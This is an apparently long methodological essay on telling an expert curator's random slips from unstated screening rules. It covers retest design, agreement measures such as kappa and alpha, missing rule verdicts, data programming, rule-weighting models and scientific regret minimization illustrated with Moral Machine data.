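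A third answer also helps when her first two answers on a paper conflict. One departure from the rules and one agreement with them cancel out, so the third answer counts for as much as a single answer would. If she departs from the rules again, there is about a 70% chance that she means to. If she follows them, there is more than a 99% chance that she means to.

However, repetition can change the behaviour a study is meant to measure. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), 308 people chose one lottery from each of 15 sets, and did this five times without feedback between rounds. In the first round, 34% made choices that all fitted a single consistent ranking of the lotteries. That share rose in every round and reached 57.5% in the fifth, while the average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

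When people chose differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou also asked them which lottery they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen first. People named their last choice 71% of the time and their first choice 25.5% of the time, and otherwise did not know. If their preferences had been stable and they had slipped equally often in both rounds, they should have named each choice about equally often. People seem to have worked out what they wanted as they went along, although they may also have remembered their last choice better.

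The curator's slip rate on the second pass may therefore differ from the rate on her original list. If she slipped on 7% of papers the first time and 3% the second, she would change between 9% and 10% of her answers. The standard formula would give a slip rate of 5%, the average of the two, but the rate on her original list was 7%. Each further pass takes her further from the conditions of her original choices, so two showings are a sensible default, with a third for papers that remain in doubt.

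### How far apart to show them

If the gap is too short, she may remember her earlier answers and repeat them, including any slips. If she did this on a third of the papers, she would change only 6.3% of her answers, which implies a slip rate of 3.3% instead of 5%. The calculation would then estimate about 100 intended departures instead of 89.

If the gap between repeats is too long, the expert may have changed her mind, and the formula will count the change as a slip. No gap length rules out both this problem and the one caused by too short a gap.

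Researchers who label text have paid little attention to how long to wait before repeating an item. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to determine the gap. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, and the longest gaps were a year.

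Two studies in the review compared different gaps between repeated annotations. In one, annotators matched the words of a sentence to those of its translation, and their self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, annotators gave ratings on a scale and became less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. In both studies, the annotators could have been forgetting their earlier answers, changing their judgements or both.

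Abercrombie and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks for their experiment. This is a reasonable starting point for the curator, but no single gap will suit every paper. She may recognise a trial with a startling result after months and forget a routine one by the next day. Whoever runs the study can ask her after each repeat whether she recognised the paper, then check whether she changed fewer answers on the papers she recognised.

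Using more than one gap is better still. Some papers could return later in the same session, others after two weeks and others after two months. This would combine the replications and repetitions that Birnbaum and Wan distinguish. If the expert changes more answers after two weeks than within a session, but no more after two months than after two weeks, fading memory is the more likely explanation for the increase. If the rate of changed answers keeps rising, her standards may be changing.

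### Order, wording and filler

The repeated papers should return in a new random order, mixed with papers she has not seen. If an unusually good trial made the next one look weak on the first pass, the same sequence could produce the same slip again, and the retest would not detect it. Dohmen and Gerasimou used the same order in their first and last rounds, with random orders in between, but they wanted to measure learning and needed to rule out order as the cause of any change.

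Scattering the repeats also avoids comparing answers a curator gave when fresh with answers the same curator gave when bored. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three annotators who labelled tweets in batches. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, and they gave longer runs of the same label in later batches. But they labelled tweets on which they all agreed at almost the same speed as tweets on which they all disagreed. A fast answer is therefore not necessarily a slip, and discarding fast answers would be a poor way to clean the data.

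The question and the material should stay the same on both passes. If the curator sees only an abstract on the first pass and the full paper on the second, a changed answer may reflect new information. Changing the layout, for example by swapping the "include" and "exclude" buttons, might expose a habit of pressing the same key, but it might also cause new slips.

A third button, for "can't decide", would help separate slips from papers on which she is torn. Dohmen and Gerasimou let participants postpone a choice, for a small fee if that choice later determined their payment. About 15% of participants did so at least once in each round, and that share hardly changed with practice. Of the 486 postponed choices, 192 involved a single pair of lotteries with awkward probabilities and no clearly better option. If the study had forced participants to choose, some of those answers might have looked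 like errors.

Other work between the two passes, or *filler*, makes earlier answers harder to remember. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label 30 dialogues each for techniques of social influence and their likely consequences. The annotators then spent two weeks labelling 174 or 175 other dialogues before labelling the first 30 again from scratch. The filler also gave them practice. Experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences per dialogue the first time and 3.27 the second, while non-experts averaged 2.45 and 2.51.

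Markiewicz and colleagues also held a question-and-answer session after the first round. They avoided using any of the dialogues as examples, but the discussion could still have affected how people labelled them. The curator's filler items should be the new papers she would be screening anyway. Until the retest is over, nobody should discuss her rules with her or show her a model's predictions, because either could change her answers.

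### Checking for drift

Comparing the number of changes towards the rules with the number away from them is a simple check for *drift*, a gradual change in the curator's standards. The comparison should use only the random sample, because every change among the retested departures is towards the rules.

With 19 changes, this check can detect only a large shift. The smallest split that would be significant at the usual 5% level is 15–4. That is a net movement of 11 papers out of 200, which would lower her departure rate from 15% to 9.5%. A shift of two or three percentage points would probably go unnoticed.

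An uneven split can occur even if her standards have not changed. If she slipped on 7% of papers on the first pass and 3% on the second, about 13 of her changes would be towards the rules and six away from them. She means to follow the rules on most papers, so most of her slips are departures from them, and greater care brings her answers closer to the rules. Fatigue on the second pass would have the opposite effect. Looking at which papers changed helps to tell these causes apart, because changes caused by care or fatigue should be scattered, whereas a new standard should affect papers of a particular kind.

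An even split can be misleading too, because opposite shifts cancel out. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, the average number of influence techniques per dialogue barely changed across all annotators, from 2.43 to 2.42. But the experts' average rose from 2.06 to 2.29, and the non-experts' fell from 2.68 to 2.51. The curator could likewise become stricter about small trials and more lenient about industry funding, leaving the overall balance unchanged. She may still notice the drift by comparing the change rate across gaps of different lengths, because drift in any direction should produce more changes after a longer gap.

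### How often people repeat their own answers

Published figures for self-agreement vary too much to replace a retest of the curator's own work. The experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues and three other sources show the range.

In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), Sanders, Kriz and colleagues asked people to rate from 0% to 100% their confidence that a still image came from a video of a given event, such as a wedding. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". For choices between gambles, Chen and Liu cite a typical range from a 2001 paper by the economist John Hey in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026).

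| Source | People and items | Gap | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers, 50 items in each of four language tasks | Two weeks | 74.2% same label |
| Sanders and colleagues | 5 annotators, 60 images each | Five months | Correlation 0.788 |
| Shvets | 1 expert, three myths, three readings each | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 for labels, 0.47–0.73 for boundaries |
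| Chen and Liu, citing Hey | Repeated choices between gambles | Not stated | 75–85% same choice |

These measures are not interchangeable. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correlation shows how similarly a person ranked the images on both occasions. Only the percentages can go into the formula for the slip rate, and only when there are two possible answers.

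For gambles, the formula gives slip rates of about 8% to 15%. At the upper end, slips could explain all of the curator's departures from her rules. The crowdworkers who judged whether comments were offensive gave the same answer twice 74.4% of the time, which also implies a slip rate of about 15%. But Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. A random sample of comments would probably have produced fewer changes, just as a random sample of the curator's papers produces fewer changes than her departures do.

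Their results also show how hard it is to explain inconsistency by looking at the items. Two researchers classified items as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective, but these labels had no significant relationship with how often people changed their answers. The two researchers also struggled to agree, with kappa values between 0.02 and 0.47 across the four tasks.

Sanders and colleagues avoided this selection problem by retesting a random subset of the images each person had already rated. People's ratings correlated more strongly with their own earlier ratings (0.788) than with other people's (0.673). But a uniform shift in someone's ratings would not lower the correlation with their earlier ones. Someone who rated every image ten points higher after five months would still have a perfect correlation. The images were also deliberately ambiguous, so the result may not apply to easier material.

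The Sumerian study is closest to the curator's situation because it followed a single expert over a long period. The expert had devised the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the changes between readings. Segment boundaries were much more stable than labels. In two of the three myths, the expert started the same label one step earlier or later in another reading about twice as often as chance would predict.

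Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and one reader cannot show how experts behave in general. Still, the slip-rate formula assumes that errors are independent, and neighbouring labels that move together are not. The study also suggests testing the parts of a judgement separately. A curator could include the same papers every time but give different reasons, and a retest that recorded only her verdicts would not show the difference.

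## How should agreement be measured when the rules give no answer?

The curator's rules give no verdict on 200 of her 1,000 papers. The 15% disagreement rate excludes these papers, but anyone reporting how well the rules match her choices has to decide how to count them. Depending on that decision, the rules match her choices on 68% to 85% of papers.

### Three measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of papers on which two verdicts match. On the 800 covered papers, it is 680/800, or 0.85. The definition doesn't specify how to treat papers with a missing verdict, so whoever calculates it must choose whether to include them in the total.

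Raw agreement can be high by chance. If the rules and the curator each excluded 95% of papers at random, they would still agree on about 90%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, describe it as agreement beyond chance, compared with the most that is possible. The formula is

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>),

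where P<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The rules include 37.5% of the covered papers, and so does she. They would therefore match by chance on 0.375² + 0.625², or 53%, which gives a kappa of 0.68. The formula assumes that both sources classified every item.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

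α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. With two sources and two possible verdicts, this becomes

α = 1 − (*n* − 1)*m* / (*n*₁*n*₂).

Here *m* is the number of items on which the sources differ, *n* is the total number of verdicts, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of verdicts of each kind. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095. Fourteen of their 20 verdicts were of one kind, so they would have agreed on more than half the items by chance.

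On the covered papers, *n* is 1,600 and *m* is 120, with 600 "include" and 1,000 "exclude" verdicts. Alpha is 0.68, the same as kappa to two decimal places. The two can differ when one source includes more papers than the other, because kappa uses each source's own inclusion rate and alpha uses the pooled rate.

Alpha can be calculated with missing verdicts when there are many observers. Krippendorff gives an example with four observers and 12 items in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. The calculation uses 40 of the remaining 41 and leaves out one because no other observer rated that item, so there is nothing to compare it with.

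With only two sources, the rules and the curator, alpha drops all 200 papers without a rule verdict because the curator's choice has no other answer to be compared with. Adding her retest answers as a third source would bring some of these papers back, but only by comparing her with herself. The result would no longer measure how well the rules match her choices.

### Why the rules may give no verdict

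Often no rule applies. For example, a publicly funded trial with 60 adults meets none of the conditions in the curator's three rules. The rule "include randomised trials with at least 100 participants" might imply leaving out smaller ones, but that depends on what she meant, which she can clarify.

A rule may also need a fact that is missing. Suppose an abstract describes a trial with 400 participants but doesn't name the funder. The rules would exclude the trial if a company paid for it and include it otherwise, and the full text would probably name the funder. Missing facts don't always matter, since an animal study is excluded whoever paid for it. But a program can hide the problem by treating a missing funding statement as evidence that no company was involved.

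Finally, two rules can conflict, as they do for a large industry-funded trial. The example avoids this by giving exclusions precedence. Suppose that 50 of the 500 papers the rules exclude are trials of this kind, and that she includes 30 of them. Without that precedence, the rules would give no answer on these 50 papers. Coverage would fall from 80% to 75%, making the rules less useful, but agreement on the covered papers would rise from 85% to 88%.

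The first problem may need a new rule, the second more information, and the third an order of precedence. A rule-derived model should therefore record why it gave no verdict.

### Four ways to count the 200 papers

The curator included 120 of the 200 papers and excluded 80. The table shows four ways of counting them.

| Treatment of the 200 papers | Agreement | Kappa | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
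| Drop them | 0.85 | 0.68 | When the rules give a verdict, how often does it match hers? |
| Count "no verdict" as a third category | 0.68 | 0.45 | On what share of all papers do the rules give her verdict? |
| Read "no verdict" as "exclude" | 0.76 | 0.49 | How well would we match her by including only what the rules include? |
| Read "no verdict" as "include" | 0.80 | 0.60 | How well would we match her by excluding only what the rules exclude? |

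The last two treatments are policies for building a reading list. Treating "no verdict" as "exclude" produces a list of 300 papers, including 240 of the 420 she chose. Treating it as "include" produces a list of 500, with 360 of her choices and 140 papers she rejected. The second policy agrees with her more often because she included most of the papers the rules didn't cover, but a reader with little time might prefer the shorter list.

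If "no answer" is counted as a third category, every paper the rules don't cover is a disagreement, because she always gives a verdict. Raw agreement is then coverage multiplied by agreement on the covered papers, 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Rules that covered 68% of the papers and matched all her choices on them would get the same score. Those rules would need extending, but her present rules may also need correcting.

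The choice of treatment can even change the label given to the result. A widely used scale calls a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" agreement and one between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". Her rules reach "substantial" agreement if we drop the 200 papers and "moderate" agreement if we count them as a third category. De Raadt and colleagues note that such guidelines are generally considered arbitrary.

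The clearest report gives both the share of papers the rules cover, 80%, and the share of those on which they agree with her, 85%. It should also give the number of papers without a verdict for each reason. A default policy's score is useful if someone intends to adopt that policy.

### Is a missing verdict missing data?

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which two people rate the same items but some ratings are missing. De Raadt and colleagues compared three versions of kappa. One drops every item that lacks a rating, and another treats "missing" as a regular category. The third, by Kilem Gwet, measures agreement on the items with two ratings but uses the other items to improve the estimate of chance agreement. For the curator, Gwet's version uses her 42% inclusion rate across all 1,000 papers, which puts chance agreement at 52% and kappa at 0.69.

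De Raadt and colleagues began with complete tables of 100 items, deleted some of the ratings and checked how closely each version of kappa recovered the original value. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of conditions. The condition closest to the curator's case has two categories and 20% of one rater's ratings deleted at random. In that condition, treating "missing" as a category lowered kappa on average by about 0.27 when the true value was 0.80, and by 0.12 to 0.13 when it was 0.40.

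The other two versions had almost no bias when ratings went missing at random. When only ratings in one category could go missing, their average error was no more than about 0.06 in the two-category tables. De Raadt and colleagues recommend dropping the incomplete items because this works about as well as Gwet's version and is easier to calculate. They advise against treating "missing" as a category.

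Whether their advice applies depends on what we want to know. They were trying to recover the kappa that two complete sets of ratings would have given. That goal makes sense for the trial with no named funder, because the rules would give a verdict if someone found the funding statement. It makes less sense for the trial with 60 adults, because no rule applies to it and there is no verdict to recover. For such papers, the third-category figure correctly measures how much of the curator's work the rules can reproduce.

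IOPS's *Alexandra de Raadt*, a summary of the lead author's 2020 thesis, mentions raters who leave an item unrated because the category they need is missing or they don't fully understand a category. It also reports that *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap with several plausible values, handles missing ratings adequately. Imputing an unknown funder could be reasonable, but imputing a verdict missing from the expert's rules would amount to writing a new rule. For ordered verdicts such as "exclude", "maybe" and "include", *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data* compares dropping, imputation and a version of Gwet's kappa as ways to handle missing ratings.

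### Error and coverage together

Machine-learning researchers face a related choice when they let a classifier decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs a classifier with a selection function that determines whether each prediction is accepted. *Coverage* is the share of items accepted, and *selective risk* is the average error on those items. Plotting risk against coverage shows how much accuracy falls as the system answers more often.

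The curator's rules have no confidence score that would trace out a full curve, but they provide several points.

| Verdicts used | Coverage | Disagreement with her choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Include" only | 30% | 20% |
| "Exclude" only | 50% | 12% |
| Both | 80% | 15% |
| Both, with "no verdict" read as "include" | 100% | 20% |
| Both, with "no verdict" read as "exclude" | 100% | 24% |

Her exclusion verdicts are more reliable than her inclusion verdicts, a difference that can't be seen in the overall 15%. The points also help in judging a new rule. Suppose a fourth rule covered 100 more papers and matched her choices on 75 of them. Disagreement would rise from 15% to 16%, which looks worse, but coverage would rise to 90%. On the 100 new papers, the rule might well do better than the "include" default, which is wrong on 40% of the uncovered papers overall.

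A fair comparison between two sets of rules holds coverage constant. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on systems that check scientific claims, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage and the area under the whole risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains that risk at a chosen threshold estimates the chance of a "silent" failure, a wrong prediction that the system accepted. A doctor could use this estimate to tell a patient how likely an accepted classification is to be wrong.

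The curator's case differs in two ways. A classifier usually abstains because its confidence is low, whereas her rules may give no answer on a paper she finds easy. The usual calculation also treats the recorded answer as correct, so it counts some of her slips as errors by the rules.

### Looking at each rule separately

A single coverage figure doesn't show which rules apply or whether they overlap. *Data programming* is a method for labelling large data sets with many imperfect rules, called *labelling functions*, each of which gives an item a label or abstains. Snorkel, a software package for this method, calculates three useful figures:

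- coverage, the share of items with at least one label;
- overlap, the share with at least two;
- conflict, the share with labels that differ.

In an example from its documentation, three functions process five items. Four items receive a label (80% coverage), three receive at least two (60% overlap), and one receives conflicting labels (20% conflict). If 50 of the curator's papers are large industry-funded trials, her conflict figure is 5%. An industry-funded animal study adds to the overlap but not to the conflict, because both rules exclude it. Her coverage in this sense is 80% with or without her tie-breaking convention, but without it the rules would give a usable verdict on only 75% of papers.

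Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, give each function two separate probabilities, so a function that seldom applies can still have high accuracy. In their simplest model, function *i* labels an item with probability β<sub>*i*</sub>, and when it does, the label is correct with probability α<sub>*i*</sub>. The function labels an item correctly with probability β<sub>*i*</sub>α<sub>*i*</sub>, incorrectly with probability β<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − α<sub>*i*</sub>), and not at all with probability 1 − β<sub>*i*</sub>.

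This simple model assumes that a function is equally likely to abstain whatever the correct label is, but the curator's rules as a whole give no verdict on 29% of the papers she included (120 of 420) and 14% of those she excluded (80 of 580). The absence of a verdict is therefore some evidence that she will include a paper.

Data programming can estimate the accuracy of each function without any correct labels, by comparing the functions with one another. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. Suppose five functions always give the same label and are right half the time, while five others make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent will estimate the accuracy of the first five at 100% and the others at 50%. Snorkel can look for such dependencies, but the curator's recorded choices are a more direct test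 of each rule.

Kappa is the wrong measure for that test. Each of her rules gives only one verdict. For example, "exclude animal studies" can only exclude a paper. When one source always gives the same verdict, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero. If she excluded 98% of animal studies, kappa would still be zero on those papers, so the raw agreement of 98% would be more informative.

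A model trained on the labels from such functions can also label items on which they all abstain. None of Ratner and colleagues' 33 functions labeled the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", which links a chemical to a disease, but a neural network trained on the functions' output identified the link correctly. A similar model could label the curator's 200 uncovered papers. Its labels would extend her stated rules to new cases, so they couldn't show that she was following a different rule.

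### Giving a rule weight only where it applies

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) uses a set of simple rules to predict how people choose between two lotteries, one shown on the left and one on the right. For example, one rule chooses the lottery with the higher minimum prize, and another chooses the one with the higher maximum. A rule that cannot rank the lotteries abstains.

For each choice, let A<sub>*f*</sub> be 1 if rule *f* makes a recommendation and 0 if it abstains. Let L<sub>*f*</sub> be 1 if it recommends the left lottery and 0 otherwise. If the rule has weight *q*<sub>*f*</sub>, the predicted probability of choosing left is

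P(left) = Σ *q*<sub>*f*</sub>L<sub>*f*</sub> / Σ *q*<sub>*f*</sub>A<sub>*f*</sub>.

The denominator counts only rules that make a recommendation, so an inapplicable rule has no effect on the prediction. The weights can change from one choice to another because each rule's score depends on 12 features, such as the difference between the lotteries' average payoffs. A rule's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all rules.

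Suppose the curator's inclusion rule has a weight of 0.5, her funding rule 0.3 and her animal rule 0.2. For a large industry-funded trial in people, the animal rule doesn't apply, so the predicted chance that she includes it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%. For a small, publicly funded trial in people, none of the rules apply, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Seror avoids this problem with two rules that always apply, one recommending left and the other right. He fitted these and ten other rules to 9,831 choice problems, most of which had more than 25 recorded answers. On problems held back for testing, the model's mean squared error in predicting the share of left choices was 0.0117. A neural-network version of expected utility theory, which values a lottery by the average usefulness of its prizes, had an error of 0.0222. The best of the established models he compared had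 an error of 0.0114, so his rules closed about 97% of the gap between those two models. A decision-tree method using summary features was more accurate still, with an error of 0.0096.

A rule's overall weight can understate its importance when the rule rarely applies. In these results, a rule based on avoiding regret produced a recommendation in only 30% of problems and carried 7.4% of the total weight, which averages about 25% in the problems where it applied. The curator's animal rule might similarly affect few papers but decide nearly all of those.

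The two rules that always applied carried 54% of the weight. Seror interprets them mainly as signs of inattention or hasty answers, but warns that they may also absorb prediction errors left by the other rules. In the curator's case, they could absorb both her slips and her unstated rules.

He also fitted the model to choices pooled across many people. A rule with 10% of the weight might be one that everybody follows occasionally or one that a few people always follow, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The curator made one choice per paper, or two if she retested it, so the weights would be much harder to estimate for her alone. The principle of judging a rule only where it applies still carries over.

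### Why agreement needs a comparison with self-agreement

None of these measures separates slips from unstated rules, because they are all calculated from the same table of verdicts. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is unrelated to how often the expert slips.

The useful comparison is between how often the rules agree with her and how often she agrees with herself on the same papers. Based on her retest, the ceiling for any set of rules is 95%, well above the 85% that her rules reach. If she had repeated only 74.5% of her answers, the ceiling would have been 85% and her rules would already have reached it. Raw agreement would have been 0.85 and kappa 0.68 in both cases.

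The ceiling also depends on how we treat the papers the rules don't cover. If we count "no verdict" as a third category, perfect rules with the same coverage could match at most 95% of her choices on the 80% of papers they cover, or 76% overall. We should compare her rules' score of 68% with that 76%.

De Raadt and colleagues point out that kappa depends on how often each category occurs, so kappas from groups of papers with different inclusion rates are generally not comparable.

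### Showing her the uncovered papers again

She can't break her rules on papers they don't cover, but her consistency can still be measured by having her judge some of those papers twice. Suppose she judges a random 50 of the 200 uncovered papers again, without seeing her earlier answers, and changes five of her answers, or 10%.

If she had no basis for these decisions beyond a general tendency to include 60% of such papers, her two answers on each paper would be independent. The probability that she included a paper once and excluded it once would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so we would expect 24 changes in 50 papers. The chance of five or fewer is about one in 100 million, so she must be responding to something in the papers that her stated rules leave out.

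The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22% for the true change rate, but even the upper end is less than half of 48%. If every paper has the same slip rate, a 10% change rate implies that she slips about 5% of the time, the same as on the covered papers. Only about ten of her 200 recorded choices would then be slips. A model derived from her choices could learn from these papers as safely as from the rest, so dropping them from the agreement figure would be no reason to drop them from the training data.

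The 48% benchmark depends on her inclusion rate. If she had included 95% of the uncovered papers, independent answers would differ only 9.5% of the time, and a 10% change rate would be no evidence that she was telling one paper from another. She might be including nearly everything the rules don't exclude, in which case that default would be her unstated rule.

A low change rate doesn't mean she has a firm view on every paper. If she never changed her mind on forty papers and decided the other ten by tossing a coin, she would also change about five answers. Remembering her earlier answers could make her look consistent too, so the gap and filler matter as much here as in the main retest.

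The reason the rules gave no verdict on a paper can help explain why she changed her answer. If most of the changes involve abstracts with no funding statement, she may be guessing the funder differently each time, and showing her the full text may be enough. If most involve trials that meet none of her rules' conditions, more information may not help, because she may not have decided what she wants. It is better to look for a rule she hasn't stated in the papers on which she gives the same answer twice.

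## Do the disagreements follow a pattern that could be stated as a rule?

The curator's retest suggests that she meant to depart from her rules on about 89 of the 800 papers they cover, but it does not show what those papers have in common. If she was following an unstated rule, her departures should be concentrated on papers that share a feature, rather than scattered across papers of every kind as slips would be.

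### Where the departures fall

Her rules would include 300 papers, but she rejected 60 of them. Forty-five of those 60 were trials run at a single hospital or clinic.

| Papers the rules would include | Number | She rejects | Share rejected | Rejections from slips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site trials | 50 | 45 | 90% | 2.5 |
| Other trials | 250 | 15 | 6% | 12.5 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 20% | 15 |

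She rejected 45 of the 50 single-site trials and 15 of the other 250. Slips could easily explain the 15 but not the 45, which is much closer to what we would see if she meant to reject all 50 and slipped on a few.

The 5% slip rate from the retest supports the same conclusion. If she means to reject *x* of the 300 papers, the expected number of rejections is 0.95*x* + 0.05(300 − *x*). Setting this equal to 60 gives *x* = 50, which is also the number of single-site trials.

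An expert's slips can cluster in one kind of paper, as hers would if single-site trials tended to have confusing abstracts. But even if she tossed a coin for every single-site trial, she would reject only about half of them. To reject 90% of them by mistake, she would have to make the same mistake almost every time, for instance because her software displayed the wrong abstract for papers from one database.

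### Using a choice-derived model as a filter

A table is enough when someone already suspects the right feature. Otherwise, a model fitted to her choices can help find it, as long as each paper is predicted by a model fitted without her choice on that paper. The usual method is to divide the 1,000 papers into ten groups, fit the model to nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every paper has a prediction.

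Suppose she rejected a multi-site trial by mistake. The model still predicts "include", because it bases its prediction on other multi-site trials and she included about 94% of those. It predicts "exclude" for single-site trials, because she rejected about 90% of them. The model therefore disagrees with her stated rules on all 50 single-site trials and on none of the other 250. This removes the 15 scattered rejections from the list of disagreements and adds the five single-site trials she included, which are probably slips that happened to agree with her stated rules.

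This works only if the model has some information about the number of sites. Without it, the model would predict "include" for all 300 papers and miss the pattern as well as the slips. The model could also miss a rule that affects only four papers, because it would have too few examples to learn it. A departure that the model fails to predict is therefore not necessarily a slip.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, work out when such a filter is better than the raw record. Let *f* be the true pattern in people's choices, and let *y* = *f* + ε be the recorded choice, where ε is random noise with variance σ². Let *g* be the prediction of a simple model, such as a set of rules. The average squared difference between the choices and the simple model is

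E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, and the second is noise that no better rule could remove. Now replace the recorded choices with the predictions *h* of a more flexible model:

E[(*h* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + E[2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)²].

This removes the noise but adds the flexible model's own errors. Agrawal and colleagues recommend using the flexible model once its errors add less than σ². They call the method *scientific regret minimization* because it counts only the simple model's errors that a better model could have avoided.

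For the curator, an inclusion counts as 1 and an exclusion as 0. If she slips 5% of the time, the true probability that she includes a paper is either 0.95 or 0.05, so the noise variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If the flexible model's errors are unrelated to those of her rules, its predicted probabilities need to be within about 0.22 (the square root of 0.0475) of the true ones.

A flexible model that made exactly the same errors as the rules would meet the condition but be useless as a filter, because the two would never disagree. The crude model whose only input was the rules' verdict had this problem.

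### Patterns in moral dilemmas

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each type of person or animal a value and added up the values on each side. It then applied a penalty if saving a side meant swerving, and another if the pedestrians on that side were crossing illegally. The flexible model was a neural network given the same information. The simple model correctly predicted 75.6% of the choices held back for testing, and the network predicted 76.8%.

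The largest difference between the simple model and the raw data was misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the humans, so the simple model was probably right. Ordinary slips could hardly have led almost all 649 people to the same answer, which suggests a recording error.

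The simple model and the network differed most when the car had to either hit a human who was crossing illegally or swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. Most people saved the human. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favoured humans over animals in any such dilemma. The next group of differences led them to a principle that favoured the young over the old.

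After four rounds of additions, the simple model was right 76.8% of the time, the same as the network. For comparison, an automatic search that started with every two-way and three-way combination of the original features reached only 75.9%.

They then preregistered predictions for three of the patterns and tested them on new participants. One was that people would be less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was a dog. All 18 comparisons supported this, with differences of 9 to 24 percentage points. Another was that, when there was no crossing signal, people would treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but give a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions about this pattern held.

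The evidence for the remaining pattern was weaker. In the original data, people were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of children who did so with an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues had predicted were significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference. As labeled, their detailed results also show the effect in the opposite direction from the original data, so either the column headings are swapped or the effect reversed.

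The curator has only 1,000 choices, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had 15 million from the Moral Machine. On small subsets of that data, their neural network did worse than the simple model, so she probably needs a simpler filter, such as a short decision tree. They relied on their network only once it predicted better than the simple model. Her filter should likewise predict held-out choices better than her rules do before anyone relies on it.

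### From a group of disagreements to a tested rule

The search for an unstated rule has four steps:

1. Collect the papers on which the rules disagree with her choices or with the model's held-out predictions.
2. Group them by features they share, or by the similarity of their text.
3. State a candidate rule for a group, precisely enough that someone else could apply it to a new paper.
4. Check whether the departures run in one direction and recur on retest, whether the candidate predicts fresh papers, and whether changing only the suspected feature changes her verdict.

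For the curator, the candidate is "exclude trials that took place at a single site".

To test whether her departures run in one direction, we can check how often she includes single-site papers that the rules would exclude. When the rules would include a paper, any departure is a rejection, whatever its cause. If she is avoiding single-site trials, she should include hardly any of the papers that the rules would exclude. If she simply finds single-site papers hard to read, she should make mistakes in both directions and include a fair number. Suppose there are 80 such papers and she included four. That is 5%, no more than her slip rate, so the departures run in one direction.

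On the retest, she should reject about 43 of the 45 single-site trials again. If the 15 other rejections were slips, she should repeat only about one of them. The five single-site trials she included should also be retested, even though they agree with her rules, because the candidate rule implies that they were slips. Repeated rejections would show that she is responding to something in these papers, but not that she is responding to the number of sites.

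Fresh papers are a stronger test. Suppose her next batch contains ten single-site trials that her stated rules would include. She should reject nine or ten if the candidate rule is right, and probably none or one if she follows only her stated rules. The most informative papers are those for which rival explanations predict different decisions. If many of the single-site trials are also small, she may instead be applying a minimum sample size above 100. Her decisions on a single-site trial with 800 participants and a multi-site trial with 110 would help show which explanation is right.

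We can also test the pattern on the 200 papers that her rules don't cover, if nobody used them to find it. Suppose 40 of them are single-site studies and she excluded 37 of those. If she excluded single-site studies at the same 40% rate as uncovered papers overall, we would expect only 16 exclusions.

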